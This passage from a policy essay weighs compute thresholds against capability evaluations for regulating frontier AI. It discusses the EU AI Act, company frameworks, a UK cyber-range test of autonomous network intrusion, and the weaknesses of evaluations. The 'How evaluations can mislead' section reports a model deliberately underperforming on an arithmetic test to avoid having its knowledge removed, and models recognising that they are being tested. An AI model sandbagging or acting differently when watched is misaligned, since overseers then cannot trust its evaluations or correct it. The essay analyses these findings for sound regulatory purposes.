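Better tests can matter more than a lower threshold. If s is the chance that the tests detect a dangerous model, and d is the number of dangerous models above the threshold, the number missed is:

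5 − s × d

A regulator that tested all 100 models with a test that caught half of the dangerous ones would miss 2.5 of them on average. A regulator that used a perfect test on only the 30 models above 10^25 FLOP would miss two and, if each test cost the same, would spend less than a third as much.

The assumption that every test costs $2 million is unrealistic, because most of the expense may come from building a test rather than running it. A cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute used in November 2026 took five months to build, but the stronger model's successful attempts used a median of $168 of computing. This favours setting a low compute threshold, running cheap automated tests on every model above it, and reserving expert testing for models that do well on them. Tests of biological skill that require experts or laboratory work would still be expensive to repeat.

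### European criteria and company thresholds

The EU's 10^25 threshold is a proxy for capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk whatever its training compute, and the European Commission's current text says these capabilities should be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model above the threshold is presumed to have them, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says a developer's rebuttal has to address the model's capabilities. Strong safeguards alone would therefore not be enough. Developers have to submit their arguments with the notification, which can be due before training ends, so the Paris company might have to argue from forecasts and smaller models. Article 52 lets developers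 of models that the Commission has designated request a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons, but it does not mention the same right for a developer whose early rebuttal failed.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for designating models that the presumption does not cover. The Commission must consider a model's number of parameters, its data, its training compute and its types of input and output. It must also consider the model's benchmark results, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use, its reach in the European market and its number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A popular model could therefore qualify partly because an ordinary failure would affect many people.

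Company safety frameworks use narrower criteria. OpenAI puts a model in its highest category for cyber risk, "Critical", if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

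| | EU classification | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber category |
|---|---|---|
| What the model is compared with | The most advanced models | Specific attacks it could carry out |
| Evidence | Compute, size, data, benchmarks, users | Mainly capability tests |
| Who decides | European Commission | OpenAI |
| Consequence | Four legal duties | Safeguards that OpenAI chooses |

The EU's comparison with the most advanced models could exclude dangerous models as the industry progresses. If several companies release models that can break into protected networks, a weaker model that can also do so might no longer match the most advanced ones, although it would be no safer. OpenAI's definition does not have this problem, but OpenAI can change it and judges its own models against it. A law could combine the strengths of both by having a public authority apply a fixed description of the danger.

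OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to inconclusive tests by increasing protection. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level, and it scaled up its tests of safeguards and security to match. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A public authority should likewise require more protection when tests are inconclusive, because waiting for proof of danger would reward developers for testing badly.

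### A hardened network

The best recent example of what evaluations can add comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into and move through by itself. The institute deliberately left a weak route in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

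| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A regulator who knew exactly how many operations were used to train each model would still have had to guess whether the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was enough for Astra to break into a hardened network.

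The result depends heavily on the test conditions, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the institute's caveats in full. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it, so the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users or cloud systems. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, like an attacker who already has a foothold but no login credentials. The next version will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and for moving around inside the network.

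These conditions make it unsafe to conclude that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. They matter less to a regulator deciding how closely OpenAI should guard the model, because a thief who stole the weights could remove many of the safeguards, and many real attackers begin with a foothold such as a stolen password.

Progress looks more gradual in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which measured how often models met security objectives on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 39%, while neither solved an "Elite" one. On the British range, by contrast, the same two models went from no successes to success in every completed run. A legal threshold based on Irregular's hard challenges would have to fall somewhere along a gradual rise. The difficulty labels also call for caution, since GPT-5.6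 Sol did slightly worse on the "Easy" challenges (14%) than on the hard ones.

### How evaluations can mislead

Full evaluations come late in a model's development. The AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November and took four days, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. By then the model had completed nearly all its training, and a thief could already have copied it. Testing can also be dangerous, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed. Developers can test saved versions earlier, but the results may soon be out of date. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, an easier British range with 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute found that a later version completed it in six of ten and also solved a range that no earlier model had solved. With only ten attempts, the rise from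 three to six could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain the newly solved range.

The results also depend on how much time, how many tokens and which prompts the testers use. If the institute had stopped every run on its hardened network after 15 hours, it would have recorded at most six successes for GPT-6.2 Astra instead of 12, and at most five for GPT-6 Astra instead of 11. It acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute reported the average number of steps completed at each level of token use, up to 100 million tokens. Regulators should ask for results in this form, because a single score doesn't show whether a model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit.

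Tests become less informative as models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated the institute's test suite, which made it hard to forecast further progress. The institute expected the hardened network to stay challenging for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that a model's true success rate is above about 78%, but they don't show whether it is 80% or 99.9%. This matters little if a law depends only on whether a model can break in at all, but if duties become stricter as the danger increases, the institute would need a harder range for each new level.

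A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This is evidence that models can notice tests, but it does not show whether they behave differently when they do.

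Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, found that a model could also deliberately underperform. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it read a document about what would happen afterwards. It got 99% right when the document gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when it read that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The setup was artificial, and the model is now old. But a law that attached duties to a test score would create a similar incentive, and a more capable model might be better at hiding its underperformance. Testers can check for this by comparing results across differently worded tests, or by briefly training the model on the task to see whether its score jumps.

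Finally, evaluations can detect only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues object to using them as the main trigger for a pause. Measuring training compute does not reveal unknown dangers either, but a compute cap can prevent the training of models that have them.

Most of these weaknesses make a model look less capable than it is. The main exceptions are test conditions easier than a real attacker would face, and models that find the answers instead of doing the work. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. In the invented example, 10% of the models above 10^25 are dangerous, and a model that the tests don't flag still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. If the tests caught only 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, that chance would be 6.6%. A regulator that knew how often its tests miss dangerous models could decide whether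 2.3% was low enough to lift the precautions, but for most dangers nobody has measured that rate.

### Whether rival governments could trust the results

Within one country, a regulator can send its own testers into a company and penalise the company for misleading them. Rival governments have much less power over each other. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and eventually monitor whether countries follow agreed standards. Countries that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips. This would put more pressure on small countries than on China, which makes its own AI chips, or on the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones.

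A country worried about a rival's models would want them tested with their safeguards off and with the best available tools. The rival would have reason to refuse, because the test could reveal military abilities and the testers might learn how to use them. The testing country would also be reluctant to share its hardest tests, since they contain details of how to attack networks or make weapons. If each side tested only its own models, both would have a reason to end the search for dangerous abilities early.

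As a partial solution, two governments could run their evaluations on the same openly available model and compare the results, much as American and Soviet scientists measured the same explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. This would reveal whether one side's testers were much less skilled or persistent. But it would check only the method, and a government could still submit a weaker model than the one its military uses, whereas a nuclear test above 150 kilotons would send out seismic waves wherever it took place.

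Inspectors could reduce this risk by recording a hash of the weights during training and checking that the tested model matches it. That requires the same chip inspections as a compute limit, so a treaty that used evaluations would still face the problems of verifying compute. The treaty could use evaluations more narrowly, for example by exempting a model from a compute cap when a country voluntarily opened it to foreign testers. It would have to rely on compute alone for models that a country kept secret.

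### Choosing developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes replacing the compute threshold with one based on company spending. A law would apply to any developer that spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American firms were building models at the frontier.

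Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at programming and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it. Such a rule also avoids some difficult questions raised by a compute threshold. If a model keeps learning while people use it, a regulator would have to decide whether all that use counts as training. If a covered model discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, the regulator would have to decide whether to cover the new model too.

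They also argue that some risks come from the company rather than from a finished model. An employee might sabotage safety systems or leak a secret training method. Dangerous behaviour may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure. A company that already has duties because of its size cannot avoid them by splitting its work into smaller training runs.

In the same year, Bommasani and colleagues advised California against generic thresholds for developers, such as number of employees. AI developers range from technology giants to small, new laboratories, so headcount does not show how advanced a company's models are. A retailer with 100,000 employees might train a harmless model to answer customers' questions, while a laboratory with 100 might train one of the best models in the world. A threshold based on AI research spending is better because it would usually include the laboratory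 and exclude the retailer.

A spending threshold misses a small developer that cheaply copies a dangerous capability, for instance by distilling a stronger model, and whether a company exceeds the threshold depends on what accountants classify as AI research. Regulators also cannot use it to choose which of a large company's many models to evaluate. Lawmakers could therefore combine it with a compute threshold. A company above the spending threshold would evaluate all its most capable models, whatever their training compute, and a smaller developer would evaluate only models above the compute threshold.

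According to *Trust but Verify*, from November 2026, California still has to decide which companies to cover as it puts SB 53 into practice. If the state based that decision on research spending, the law would also cover companies that use most of their compute for experiments, including those that find ways to build dangerous capabilities with fewer operations.
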